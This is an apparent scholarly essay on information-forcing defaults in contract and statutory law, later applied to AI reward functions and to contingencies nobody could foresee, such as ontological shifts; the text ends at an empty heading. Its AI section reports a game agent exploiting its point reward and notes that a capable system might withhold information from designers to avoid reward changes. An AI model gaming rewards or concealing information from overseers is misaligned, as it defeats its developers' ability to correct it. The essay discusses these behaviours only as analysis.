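# Why information-forcing defaults fail for contingencies no one could foresee

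## Gaps in instructions and the default rules that fill them

In law, a default rule applies when a contract, a statute or some other instruction leaves a point open. Most default rules give the writers roughly what they would have chosen. A few impose a result the writer would dislike, to give the writer a reason to state a preference beforehand. Contract lawyers call these penalty defaults or information-forcing defaults, and scholars have since applied the idea to statutes and environmental regulation. The method depends on somebody foreseeing the gap. This raises the questions of whether it can work when nobody could have done so and, if it can't, what should fill the gap. These questions matter for contracts and statutes, and also for AI systems, whose designers write instructions for situations they may lack the concepts to describe.

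### A silent contract and a court that must decide

A baker orders a hundred sacks of flour from a mill. The contract has a price, a quantity and a delivery date, but no date for payment. The mill wants its money on delivery, the baker wants to pay at the end of the season, and they go to court. The judge has to rule for one of them, even though nothing in the contract answers the question.

When a contract doesn't say when payment is due, courts hold that it is due on delivery. In *Statutory Default Rules* (2008), the law professor Einer Elhauge uses this rule as an example of how courts reason about gaps. He explains that courts apply it because they believe most people who sign such contracts would want it, not because they believe the parties meant it.

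Craswell (1998) points out in *Contract Law*, an encyclopedia survey of the field, that a judge who refused to enforce any contract with a gap in it would still be applying a default rule, because the refusal would fix what the parties owe each other (nothing) when their contract does not. The only contract that would need no default rule is what economists call a complete contingent contract, which sets out each party's rights and duties in every possible state of affairs. Nobody has ever written one, so some default always applies, and the judge can only choose which one.

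The following terms apply to contracts and to other kinds of instructions. The *specifier* is whoever writes the instruction, such as the contracting parties, a legislature or the designers of an AI system. The *interpreter* is whoever must apply it, such as a court, an agency or the AI system itself. A *gap* is a case in which the instruction gives no answer, or gives one that ignores a fact the specifier would have cared about. A *default rule* is the rule that governs a gap unless the specifier has written something else.

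The second half of the definition of a gap covers the many instructions that look complete but are not. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract seems to include every term, yet the parties do not intend delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Insurance policies have the same problem on a larger scale. When policyholders first claimed for destroyed electronic data, their policies covered damage to "tangible property". *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) reports that some courts held data to be tangible property and others held that it was not. None of them treated the policy as leaving the subject out, and all of them based their answer on wording written before the question existed.

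### Two ways to set a default

The payment rule is a *best-estimate default*, meaning the interpreter picks the result that best serves the specifier's probable preferences. Contract scholars usually call such rules majoritarian or market-mimicking. Craswell gives two economic reasons for them. When a term would be worth the trouble of writing, a default that matches what most parties want saves them that trouble. When a term would not be worth writing, as with very unlikely events, the parties will leave the default in place whatever it is, so it should be a good one.

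With an *information-forcing default*, the rule-maker chooses a result that the specifier dislikes, expecting the specifier to write a different term and so reveal something that the court or the other party did not know. The rule fails if the specifier leaves the default in place, because the specifier then suffers the bad result and no one learns anything.

The Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute that governs sales of goods in almost every US state, contains a rule of each type. If the parties leave out the price, the court supplies a reasonable price at the time of delivery, but if they leave out the quantity, the court will not enforce the contract. The quantity rule looks strange on a best-estimate view, because two firms that signed a sales contract did not want to trade zero units, and a court could often estimate the quantity from last year's orders.

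The law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner coined the term "penalty default" in their 1989 article *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*. They explained that the law treats a missing price and a missing quantity differently because of who can supply each more easily. A court can work out a missing price from the market. The right quantity depends on the buyer's plans and the seller's capacity, and a court would have to reconstruct both from evidence, at public expense and after the two sides have fallen out. The parties could have written the number down in a few seconds. The law therefore penalizes both of them for leaving it out, so commercial parties include it.

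In that case, both parties know roughly how much they want to trade, and neither has anything to hide. In the more famous example, one party would prefer not to speak.

### Hadley v. Baxendale

In 1854 a miller sued a carrier in an English court for delivering a crankshaft late. The mill could not run without the shaft, and the miller wanted the profits he lost while it stood idle. The court ruled against him, holding that a victim of breach can recover losses that arise in the usual course of things and losses that both parties could reasonably have contemplated when they made the contract. The carrier could not have foreseen that this delay would shut down a mill.

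A miller can still get protection against such a loss by telling the carrier beforehand and having the carrier agree to cover it. The limit on damages is therefore a default, and the question is why the law should require the customer with the unusual loss to speak up. Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, sets out economists' standard model for answering this. In this model, carriers compete, so they charge what a shipment costs them. Each shipper knows her own circumstances and the law. Carriers know the overall mix of shippers but cannot tell them apart by looking at their parcels.

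Suppose nine in ten shippers lose 100 if their parcel is late, and one in ten loses 1,000. Each parcel has a 20% chance of delay, which the carrier can cut to 5% with a precaution that costs 50 per parcel.

The precaution costs 50. For an ordinary shipper, it reduces the expected loss from 20 to 5, which saves only 15, so it would be a waste. For the high-loss shipper, it reduces the expected loss from 200 to 50, which saves 150. Ideally the carrier would take the precaution only for the one parcel in ten that belongs to a high-loss shipper, but it has to know which parcel that is.

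Under full liability, the carrier pays whatever loss a delay causes. Nine in ten shippers would lose 100 from a delay and one in ten would lose 1,000, so the average loss is 190 and the carrier expects to pay out 38 per parcel. Taking precautions with every parcel would cut that payout to 9.5 but cost 50, so the carrier doesn't take them and adds 38 to everybody's bill. A high-loss shipper who doesn't disclose her potential loss pays that 38. If she discloses it, the carrier takes the precaution and charges her 100, which is 50 for the precaution plus 50 in expected compensation. Disclosure would cost her an extra 62 and gain her nothing, because she is fully covered either way.

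If the default instead caps liability at 100, the carrier expects to pay out 20 per parcel and adds 20 to every bill. A high-loss shipper who keeps quiet pays that 20 and also bears a 20% chance of an uncovered loss of 900, which adds an expected 180. Her expected total is 200, while speaking still costs her 100.

| Default rule | Cost to the high-loss shipper if she stays silent | Cost if she speaks |
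|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 38 | 100 |
| Liability capped at 100 | 200 | 100 |

Identifying herself costs the high-loss shipper the same in both rows, so the cap works only by making silence worse for her. For every ten parcels, precautions and expected losses total 380 when she stays silent and 280 when she identifies herself. The ordinary shippers also gain, because under full liability each paid 18 extra to subsidise her.

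This leaves out the cost of negotiating a special clause, which determines how much the default matters. If a clause costs less than 18, ordinary shippers would sign away full liability, and the two groups would separate under either rule, though nine shippers in ten would write clauses under full liability and only one in ten under the cap. If it costs more than 100, the high-loss shipper would keep quiet even under the cap. Between 18 and 100, the groups separate only under the cap, the unwelcome default. Adler reports that Lucian Bebchuk and Steven Shavell, who worked out a formal version of the model, found that full liability can be the better default if high-loss shippers will stay silent anyway, since carriers then at least weigh the true average loss when they decide how careful to be.

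### Which gaps a default can influence

The missing quantity and the late crankshaft correspond to the two reasons Ayres and Gertner gave why parties leave gaps that a default rule could affect. One is the cost of drafting. Parties leave out a term when the time and legal work needed to think through a contingency and agree on it seem to outweigh the benefit. The other is strategic silence. A party withholds information that would improve the contract as a whole because she knows that revealing it would reduce her own share. A penalty makes leaving a gap less attractive in both cases. It makes the term worth drafting in the first and removes the advantage of keeping quiet in the second.

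In both cases the specifier already has the information or could get it with some effort. The high-loss shipper knows she will lose 1,000. The penalty changes what she does with this knowledge but does not help produce it.

Even then, an information-forcing default can fail. Adler's main objection to the standard model is that it treats the size of the loss as certain. In practice, a delay may or may not cause a loss. The miller might have had a mechanic who could restart the mill without the shaft. The unusual shipper is then one who is more likely to suffer a loss of any given size, including an ordinary one. If she speaks up, the carrier will charge her for both the extra protection and the higher chance that she will claim at all. By staying quiet, she keeps ordinary cover at a price that other shippers subsidise.

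This can be enough to keep her silent even when speaking costs nothing. In a variant with the same carrier and cap, the nine ordinary shippers lose 100 in only one delay out of ten, while the unusual one loses 400 in every delay. The ordinary shippers hardly ever claim, so the carrier adds only 3.8 to each bill. If the unusual shipper keeps quiet, she pays this 3.8 and has a 20% chance of an uncovered loss of 300, for an expected total of 63.8. If she speaks, she pays 50 for the precaution and 20 for expected compensation, a total of 70. She therefore keeps quiet, although the precaution would have been worth taking, because her delays cost 80 in expectation without it, compared with a total of 70 with it.

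How often this happens is an empirical question that nobody in the exchange claimed to have settled. Ayres and Gertner, and Bebchuk and Shavell, accepted the point when they replied. Adler writes in *Hadley reprise* that they stressed that such silence is neither inevitable nor necessarily common, and he agrees. Craswell mentions a more ordinary failure that may matter more in practice: the parties may forget to write around the default and be left with a rule that was never meant to suit them. This failure is a little closer to the case where the parties could not have thought of the contingency at all.

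### Do penalty defaults exist?

For about sixteen years, legal scholars discussed penalty defaults with little doubt that the law contained some. Then the law professor Eric Posner (2006) argued in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* that the penalty default is, in a phrase Boardman quotes, "a theoretical curiosity that has no existence in contract doctrine". In the same symposium issue of the Florida State University Law Review, the economist Eric Maskin asked whether there is a theoretical rationale for such rules. Ayres read Maskin as denying that they are efficient, and answered both men in that issue with *Ya-Huh* (2006), which maintained that penalty defaults exist and that they should.

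Part of the difficulty is that the same rule can be described as a best-estimate default or an information-forcing one. In the shipping example, a cap of 100 is what nine shippers in ten would choose, and it also makes the tenth speak. A sceptic and an enthusiast can disagree about which of these effects is the rule's purpose and which is incidental, but the shippers behave the same way on either account.

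Boardman looks to insurance for a clearer example of a penalty default. Courts read ambiguous contract terms against the party that drafted them, a doctrine called *contra proferentem*. In insurance disputes, many courts openly apply it to punish insurers so that they will redraft the clause. Posner had concluded that the doctrine was not a penalty default, but Boardman argues that it is, which would mean that at least one penalty default exists.

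She also thinks it is a bad one. An insurer can tolerate the penalty as long as its competitors bear it equally and policyholders pay for it through their premiums. When insurers do redraft their policies, the information is meant to reach consumers, who are hard to inform. The doctrine sometimes even widens the misunderstanding between insurers and policyholders.

The question of classification can stay open here, since the shipping example shows that the mechanism is coherent and the missing-quantity rule is a fairly plain case of it. Boardman's more useful second finding is that even a real, intended penalty can draw out very little information if the specifier can pass the burden on to someone else.

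### From contracts to statutes

Legislatures also leave gaps, and Elhauge divides the default rules that fill them in the same way. *Preference-estimating* rules are best-estimate defaults. *Preference-eliciting* rules are information-forcing defaults, under which the court adopts a reading that differs from the legislature's most likely preference to provoke the legislature into stating what it wants. Elhauge uses "preferences" to mean the policies that the legislative process, with its committees, vetoes and elections, would enact if it took up the issue, rather than the preferences of any individual legislator.

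In Elhauge's scheme, a court uses an eliciting rule only when it cannot confidently estimate the legislature's preferences and there is what he calls a "significant differential likelihood of legislative correction". Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules*, had already put the trade-off in similar terms, requiring that the better chance of a legislative response outweigh whatever weak evidence the court has that another reading is closer to what the legislature wants.

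Suppose a court thinks reading A of a statute has a 55% chance of matching the legislature's preference and reading B has a 45% chance. If A is wrong, the people it hurts have no lobby, so the chance of a correction is only 10%. If B is wrong, it hurts people whom legislators listen to, so the chance of a correction is 80%. Adopting A then leads to the right law 59.5% of the time (55% immediately, plus 10% of the remaining 45%), while adopting B does so 89% of the time (45% immediately, plus 80% of the remaining 55%). Leaving aside any harm done before a correction, the court does better to adopt B, even though it thinks B is probably wrong.

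If the court is 95% sure of A, choosing A becomes better, leading to the right law 95.5% of the time against 81% for B. A is also better if the legislature is equally likely to correct either mistake. With the original odds and an 80% chance of correction on both sides, A leads to the right law 91% of the time and B 89%. For B to be the better choice, the legislature must therefore be more likely to correct a mistaken B than a mistaken A, however often it responds overall.

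Elhauge uses the condition to explain why courts often read unclear statutes in favour of groups with little political power. His examples include the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, and the Supreme Court's 2006 *Hamdan* decision on the trial rights of detainees at Guantánamo Bay. The detainees had no influence in Congress, so a ruling against them would have stood even if Congress disagreed with it. The ruling in their favour predictably led Congress to pass a statute.

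The parties to a contract have to write their own term before they sign. A legislature can anticipate the court's default and draft around it, but it can also amend the statute after a court rules, even if it did not foresee the problem.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

The designers of an AI system are also specifiers. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its actions, they write a reward function that assigns a value to each action in each situation. The system learns to behave in ways that score well. This is fine if the function matches what people care about in every situation, but it hardly ever does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for collecting points. The system learned to circle among the targets because that earned more points than finishing the race.

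Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that errors in reward functions are a version of a problem economists already study, that of incomplete contracts. An employment contract specifies what a worker will receive for which actions in which circumstances. A complete contract would align the worker's interests with the employer's in every circumstance, but nobody can write one, so economists study how to write good incomplete ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI researchers should treat reward functions the same way and expect them to contain errors.

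Most of the reasons for gaps in contracts have a counterpart in reward functions. Designers, like parties to a contract, may decide that covering more cases is not worth the effort. Some rewards are useless because no known training method could teach them, just as some contract terms are useless because no court could verify whether the condition had occurred. Parties sometimes leave a point open on purpose, planning to renegotiate or let a judge settle it when more is known. Designers can likewise plan to revise a reward function or have a third party complete it. Designers also leave out cases they did not think of and, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add, perhaps could not have thought of.

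Strategic silence carries over less well to reward design. A designer does not haggle with a machine over its reward function as the miller might haggle with a carrier, and has no obvious motive for hiding a preference from it. (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield allow for exceptions. Designers sometimes withhold information during training because the system learns better without it, and a capable system might withhold information if it expected its designers to change its rewards.) So the situation that made *Hadley* the textbook case, in which the specifier knows the answer and gains by concealing it, is mostly absent. That leaves the effort of drafting for an information-forcing default to act on. If a system stopped work whenever its instructions ran out, its designers would find the stoppages expensive and would have a reason to think harder about unusual cases before releasing it. That pressure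 could be useful, and it would work the way the missing-quantity rule does.

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2025) extends the comparison to large language models, the systems behind present-day chat assistants. Developers commonly train these models by fitting a reward function to human judgments of which of two answers is better. The function reflects what people prefer in the situations that the developers or raters happened to supply, and it may fail to generalise to others. Because of such a gap, a model may learn to give long-winded answers that score as "helpful".

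Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also give an example of how people cope with gaps without a penalty default. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and its reward function counts only the boxes it moves. After training, somebody puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over. A human mover with the same contract would walk around the vase, because she knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would probably feel bad about breaking it. Courts and social custom have in effect added a term to her contract that neither party wrote. The robot cannot consult such implied terms, and the researchers conjecture that any robust solution will need to give it a way to do so.

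They do not think a fixed list of norms would be enough. The boxes might contain medical supplies that injured people need urgently, in which case nobody cares about a vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those same people. Consulting the surrounding norms amounts to a best-estimate default that uses a community's customs as evidence of what the specifier would have wanted.

The vase is an easy gap in one respect, because the designers knew what a vase is and might have mentioned it if they had had more time or a longer checklist. A gap that they could not have put into words is much harder. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things, properties and states it uses to model the world. An AI system that keeps learning may replace its ontology with another, in which the things its goal refers to may no longer have any clear counterpart. After such an *ontological shift*, the instruction has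 a gap in every term, because the designers had only the old concepts to write it in.

If that description is right, an argument follows that would rule out the information-forcing approach for such cases:

1. An information-forcing default works only through anticipation. The specifier has to think of the gap, see that the unwelcome rule would govern it, and write a term to escape. (A legislature that corrects a ruling afterwards looks like an exception.)
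2. Some gaps no specifier can anticipate, however large the penalty and however much effort the specifier is willing to spend.
3. Ontological shifts in AI systems are gaps of this kind.
4. So another rule must govern them. The candidates are a best estimate of what the designers would have wanted, deference to someone who can decide once the gap has appeared, and a cautious fallback that limits the possible loss.

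## What it means for a contingency to be unforeseen

The argument against information-forcing defaults requires gaps that no specifier can anticipate. Whether such gaps exist depends partly on what "unforeseen" means, and writers use the word in several senses. Anderlini, Felli and Postlewaite, in *Courts of Law and Unforeseen Contingencies*, use it for events that the parties know may happen but cannot describe well enough to put in a contract. Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli earlier circulated a paper about "undescribable" contingencies under the title "Unforeseen Contingencies". By contrast, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, mean possibilities that a person does not think about when making a decision.

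### Five conditions under one word

Suppose a company hires a contractor to put up an office building next to a railway station. Their contract might be silent about an event for any of these reasons:

- **They judged it too unlikely to write about.** If a flood would cost 100,000 and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening during construction, the expected loss is 10. A flood clause would cost more than that to draft.
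- **They expect its effects but cannot describe it.** Both firms think a better fireproofing material will come onto the market before they finish, and they know roughly what it would be worth to them. They cannot say what it will be made of.
- **They know only that there is something they have not thought of.** Every earlier project surprised them, so they set aside a tenth of the budget for surprises they cannot name.
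- **They have a name for it but not its defining properties.** The company asks for "low-emissivity" windows because a neighbour praised them, and could not say what makes a window one.
- **They have not conceived of it at all.** If they had signed in 1900, neither could have written a clause about wireless internet reception.

The last condition is a lack of *awareness*. Being aware of a possibility means having the concepts needed to think of it, which is different from knowing whether it is true. A lack of awareness is easy to confuse with inattention. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, give the example of a buyer who has never considered that builders digging near a railway station may find an unexploded bomb from the Second World War. The buyer knows what a bomb is but has never connected bombs with this site. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard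 State Space Models of Unawareness*, distinguish between failing to attend to something, lacking the concepts to conceive of it, and being unable to process a sentence, for instance because it is too long. A reminder or a checklist corrects inattention, but someone who lacks the concept needs to be taught it.

Neither failure is the same as giving an event zero probability. Dekel and colleagues suggest testing for the difference by seeing whether an uninformative statement can change the person's decision. For example, "There may or may not be a bomb under the site" rules nothing out. A company that had considered bombs and given them zero probability would ignore the statement, while one that had never thought of them might order a survey.

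### What one party misses and what everybody misses

For each condition, it also matters whether somebody else at the table has what the company lacks.

| Condition | Only the company misses it | Both parties miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Judged too unlikely | The contractor has records of frequent floods | Both wrongly think floods are very rare |
| Effects expected, event indescribable | The contractor has seen a prototype of the new material | Nobody has made the material yet |
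| "Something we have not thought of" | The contractor could name several likely surprises | Neither could name one |
| Name without defining properties | The contractor knows how the windows work | Both copied the term from a catalogue |
| Not conceived | The contractor knows about radon gas, which the company has never heard of | It is 1900 and the subject is wireless internet |

When only the company fails to foresee a contingency, the law has to get the contractor to disclose it, much as the rule in *Hadley* had to get the high-loss shipper to disclose its potential losses. If the contractor fails to foresee it too, neither party has anything to disclose, though an engineer outside the contract might know about it. Saying that "everybody" failed to foresee a contingency therefore always refers to everybody in some particular group.

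### Events nobody can describe but everybody can price

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, showed that in many economic models, being unable to describe an event in advance does not limit what the parties to a contract can achieve. The parties ultimately care about payoffs, so they can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

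Their simplest illustration involves a buyer who will need one particular good, although nobody can yet say which. Say the right good will be worth 100 to the buyer, any other will be worth nothing, and the right one will cost the seller 60 to make. The contract lets the seller propose a good when the time comes, and the buyer either accepts it and pays 100 or rejects it and pays nothing. The seller can sell only the right good, so she proposes that one and makes 40. To share the gain, she pays the buyer 20 when they sign. (The contract assumes that the buyer cannot reject the good and then haggle for a lower price.)

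This works because the parties know beforehand what the right good will be worth. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, considers a harder case in which a producer spends money on research that raises the good's value to the buyer, and the buyer spends money on an input that lowers the producer's costs. By the time they trade, both know the value and the cost, but a court can observe neither.

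Under Maskin's contract, the buyer announces the value, the producer announces the cost, and the price is the sum of the two announcements plus a constant they agreed on at signing. Suppose the value is 100, the cost is 40, each side has spent 10 beforehand, and the constant is −70. The price is then 70, and each side ends up 20 ahead. If the producer's research adds 1 to the value, the price rises by 1, so she keeps the whole benefit of her research. If the buyer's input takes 1 off the cost, the price falls by 1, so he keeps the saving. Both therefore have a reason to spend the efficient amount.

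The buyer values the good at 100 but is tempted to announce 70, which would cut the price to 40. To prevent this, the contract allows the producer to challenge his announcement. He then pays her a fine and must choose between buying the good for 85 and declining it at no further charge. A buyer who valued the good at 70 would decline, but this buyer accepts, which reveals that he lied. If he declines, the challenge fails and the producer must pay twice the fine to a third party, which deters her from challenging honest announcements. The buyer can challenge her announcement of the cost in the same way. Both expect to be caught if they lie, so both tell the truth, and the contract never has to specify what the good is.

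Among other conditions, the general theorem requires that any fact the contract depends on must affect what the parties want at the time of trade. In one of Maskin and Tirole's counterexamples, a widget comes out blue if the worker made an effort and red if he did not, and nobody cares about the colour. If the parties foresaw the colours, they could pay the worker for blue widgets and spare him the risk of a poor widget that was not his fault. Otherwise, they have to tie his pay to quality, and he bears that risk. Renegotiation is also a problem, because the two sides would rather split a fine between themselves than hand it to a third party. Maskin solves this by making the fine a gamble, which hurts a risk-averse party without enriching the other on average.

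The contract also needs an unusually capable court to administer announcements, challenges and fines, and to check that the goods fit circumstances the contract never described. Anderlini and colleagues note that the result requires a court with "large discretionary authority" and goes well beyond actual practice. Maskin offers his contract as a teaching device, and the theorem concerns what rational parties could achieve in principle.

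Its most important condition is that the parties can assign probabilities to their possible payoffs. Suppose the finished good gives off a vapour that ruins 500 worth of the buyer's stock, and neither side had considered anything like this. The good is now worth −400 to the buyer. Applied mechanically, the formula sets a price of −430, so the producer owes the buyer 430 on top of the 50 she spent on research and production. She loses 480 on a deal she expected to earn her 20. She accepted the formula, and the constant in it, because she thought the value would be near 100, so the contract has a gap even though it sets a price.

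Maskin accepts that real people may be unable to forecast their payoffs. Pram and Schipper use the same point to distinguish the older work on indescribable events from the newer work on unawareness. In Maskin and Tirole's model, the parties are aware of every possible payoff but cannot describe the events that lead to it, whereas unaware parties may fail to foresee the payoffs too.

### Knowing that something is missing

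People who suspect that they have not thought of every possibility have *awareness of unawareness*. They cannot write a clause for an event they have not thought of, but they can act on the suspicion.

The economist David Kreps proposed detecting whether a person thinks her list of cases is incomplete by asking how much flexibility she wants to keep. As Dekel and colleagues describe his work, someone who believed her list was complete would lose nothing by deciding today what to do in each case. If she wants to leave the choice open even within a case she has named, she must expect to learn something about it that she cannot yet state. For instance, a company might want to wait until installation to choose its fireproofing, even after specifying the building's size and use.

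Kreps represents this by splitting each named case into hidden sub-cases and adding up the payoff of the best available option in each. If one material yields 10 in one sub-case and nothing in another, and a second material does the reverse, then committing to either is worth 10 and keeping both open is worth 20. The sub-cases are inferred from her preferences. Dekel and colleagues show that different sets of sub-cases can fit the same preferences, even when one set contains all of another plus additional sub-cases. The number of sub-cases therefore doesn't measure how much she thinks she is missing.

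Kreps's chooser also acts as if she could attach payoffs to things she cannot describe, much like Maskin and Tirole's parties. Dekel and colleagues therefore doubt that the approach leads to a distinct theory of contracts. A person who suspects that something is missing but has no idea how bad it could be can still keep her options open. Unlike Kreps's chooser, she has no way to work out how much that is worth.

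### A name without its defining properties

Someone can also refer to a thing without understanding what defines it. Halpern and Piermont (2018), in *Partial Awareness*, model a buyer who has read about quantum computers and wants one. She knows that some property distinguishes them from ordinary computers, but she has never heard of the quantum property that does. In their logic, she is aware of the *concept* of a quantum computer but unaware of one of the *properties* that define it.

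In their worked example, a firm is selling one machine to a buyer who can recognise a property P. She wants the machine only if it has both P and another property, Q, for which neither she nor the firm has a word. She considers three situations possible. In two of them, "quantum computer" means a machine with both properties, and in the third it means something with neither.

| Situation | What "quantum computer" means | Is the machine one? | Does the buyer want it? |
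|---|---|---|---|
| The machine has P and Q | Has P and Q | Yes | Yes |
| The machine has P only | Has P and Q | No | No |
| The machine has neither | Has neither | Yes | No |

If both sides were aware of Q, they could agree on a sale that goes through only if the machine has Q. They can't write that contract. If they required only that the machine be a quantum computer, the buyer would end up with a useless machine in the last situation. But she can demand a quantum computer that has P. Only the first situation meets this condition, so the contract gives the same results as the one she could not write.

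For this to work, the buyer must know the name and how its meaning might vary, so that she can add P to rule out the wrong meaning. Whoever enforces the contract must be able to find out what the name means. Halpern and Piermont's general result also assumes that the parties' preferences depend only on properties and concepts they are aware of. A buyer who had never heard of quantum computers could not consider what one would be worth to her.

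In the example, it also matters whether the seller knows more than the buyer. Suppose he knows about Q. If the buyer knows this, she can learn something from his silence, because a seller whose machine had Q would explain it to make the sale. If she is unsure whether he knows, she can learn nothing from it. A buyer who has the concepts and lacks only the facts can protect herself with a conditional contract, but a buyer with no word for Q, or concept that can stand in for it, cannot write the condition.

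### Why an ordinary list of states cannot represent unawareness

Economists usually model uncertainty with a list of possible states of the world. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains, and a person knows an event has occurred if it occurs in every state she considers possible. This model is hard to apply to someone who has never conceived of a possibility.

Dekel and colleagues' survey gives the example of a basketball fan to whom it has never occurred that the NBA might put a team in Toulouse. He does not know that it will, and he does not know that he does not know. An early attempt to model this unawareness used a scientist who has never thought of the ozone layer breaking down. The model has two states, one in which the ozone is disintegrating and one in which it is not. If it is disintegrating, she learns this from an odd experimental result. If it is not,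 she learns nothing and considers both states possible. Like the fan, she then does not know that the ozone is disintegrating and does not know that she does not know. But she still considers disintegration possible, which is hard to reconcile with its never having occurred to her.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that the problem is general. They made three assumptions:

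- If you are unaware of something, you are also unaware of being unaware of it.
- If you are unaware of something, you do not know it, and you do not know that you do not know it.
- You never know that you are unaware of a specific thing. (You may know that you are unaware of something or other.)

They added that people know trivial truths, such as that it is either raining or not raining. From these assumptions it follows that nobody is ever unaware of anything:

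1. Suppose the fan is unaware of the Toulouse team. By the first assumption, he is unaware of being unaware of it.
2. Apply the second assumption to his unawareness. He does not know that he does not know that he is unaware of the team.
3. By the third assumption, he never knows that he is unaware of the team. "He does not know that he is unaware of the team" is therefore true in every state on the list.
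4. The model identifies a statement with the set of states in which it is true. A statement that is true in every state is thus the same event as "it is either raining or not raining", which he knows. So he does know what step 2 says he does not know, which is a contradiction.

Roughly, this is because the states serve as both the modeller's and the fan's descriptions of how the world might be, and the fan's descriptions should leave out whatever he has not thought of.

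Fritz and Lederman object that the theorem shows less than the paper's title claims. A model includes some states only to represent what a person considers possible, and they see no reason for the three assumptions to hold in those states too. They give a three-state model in which all three assumptions hold in the state that represents the actual situation, and the person is unaware of something in that state. In *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2024) also proposes a way to keep unawareness within the standard model.

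But Fritz and Lederman also prove an impossibility result whose assumptions need to hold only in the actual situation. It assumes that anyone aware of "not A" is aware of A, and that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of A and of B. They reject the second assumption for conceiving, because their model treats all contradictions as one event. Someone without the concept of a black hole can conceive of there being a sheep and no sheep. In the model, this is the same event as there being a black hole and no black hole, so they can conceive of that conjunction without being able to conceive of a black hole. For awareness of sentences, Fritz and Lederman think the assumption may well hold. Instructions consist of sentences, and a specifier who can write "fire and flood" can write "flood", so there is a good case for using a model that keeps track of vocabulary for instructions.

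### A lattice of two concepts

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replace the single list with several, one for each level of awareness. With two concepts, rain and a revolution in Haiti (an example from Dekel and colleagues' survey), there are four levels:

| Concepts available | States on the list |
|---|---|
| Neither | One state, which mentions neither |
| Rain | Rain; no rain |
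| Revolution | Revolution; no revolution |
| Rain and revolution | Four states, one for each combination |

One level is above another if it includes all of the other's concepts and more. Neither the rain level nor the revolution level is above the other, since neither includes the other. The levels form a *lattice*, meaning that any two levels have a lowest level that includes both and a highest level that both include. Moving down a level erases any concept the lower level lacks, so at the rain level "rain and revolution" becomes "rain".

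Suppose it is raining and there is a revolution, but an investor has only the concept of rain. Her state is "rain" on the two-state list. That list does not mention revolutions, so "there is a revolution" is neither true nor false on it. The same goes for "there is a revolution or there isn't", so the model does not credit her with knowing it. This blocks the proof, because "she does not know that she is unaware of a revolution" cannot be expressed in the states at her level and so is no longer true in every state.

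The lattice also shows how unawareness affects choices. The investor can buy an umbrella, save her money or invest it in Haiti. The umbrella pays 5 in rain and 6 otherwise, and saving pays 0 in rain and 8 otherwise. Investing pays 10 without a revolution and loses 100 with one. If she implicitly assumes that there is no revolution, she expects 10 from investing whatever the weather, so she invests. Then somebody remarks that there may or may not be a revolution, and she moves up to the four-state list. If she puts the chance of a revolution at 10%, she expects to lose 1 by investing, so she will buy the umbrella or save instead.

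With two people, the lattice distinguishes what only one of them misses from what both miss. In an example from *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper 2025), two firms bid for a project with three cost items, a, b and c. The first firm has thought of a and b, which will cost it 23 and 41, for a total of 64. The second has thought of b and c. Their pooled awareness is the lowest level that includes everything either firm has thought of, which here is all three items. Once the first firm hears of c, it adds 16 and its total becomes 80. Pram and Schipper design auctions to bring about this kind of pooling. A fourth item that neither firm had thought of would lie outside the pooled level, and neither could learn of it from the other.

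The lattice represents a complete lack of conception better than it represents the intermediate conditions. Halpern and Piermont point out that Heifetz and colleagues' framework cannot express awareness of unawareness, and that a purely state-based model cannot represent a concept whose defining properties a person does not know. Fritz and Lederman's models can represent someone who knows that she is unaware of something, even though there is no particular thing she knows she is unaware of.

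### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

Courts sometimes release people from contracts because of events that they could have foreseen. Anderlini and colleagues describe the Mayer family, who sold their business to a tax-exempt cancer institute in 1951 in a deal modelled on ones the tax authorities had approved. The authorities rejected the tax treatment the deal relied on, and the Mayers sued to get the business back. The trial court ruled for them. The appeals court found it "untenable" to say they had taken on the risk just because the tax authorities' decision was "in a sense" foreseeable. In another case, a federal agency cancelled a company's contract to harvest timber after a fire on neighbouring land. The court upheld the cancellation, asking whether the parties had considered that the forest might lose its capacity to regrow, rather than whether they should have.

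An event is unforeseen if the parties did not think of it, and unforeseeable if they could not have. Whether they could have thought of it depends on four factors.

Whether a contingency is unforeseen depends on the specifier, since a forester may anticipate a problem with regrowth that a lawyer would not. It also depends on the time, as the clause about wireless internet shows, and on how hard the specifier searches. Dekel and colleagues think that contracting parties could usually include the contingencies they miss if they took enough time. For example, the company building next to the station might have learned about the bomb by spending a day in the city archives.

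Whether a contingency is foreseeable also depends on how broadly it is described. Almost anyone can foresee that something in the ground will delay the digging, but very few could foresee a wartime bomb under the north-east corner. The broadest descriptions make general clauses possible because they cover nearly every event, but they give little guidance on what to do when one happens.

The claim that no penalty could make a specifier anticipate certain gaps allows for unlimited effort, but it does not specify who is searching, when, or how specific the description has to be. The designers of an AI system may be unable to name the concepts that will replace its present ones but still able to write a sentence that begins "if your concepts change". Whether an ontological shift is unforeseeable therefore depends on how specifically they must describe it.

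## Why a penalty cannot draw out a term nobody can conceive

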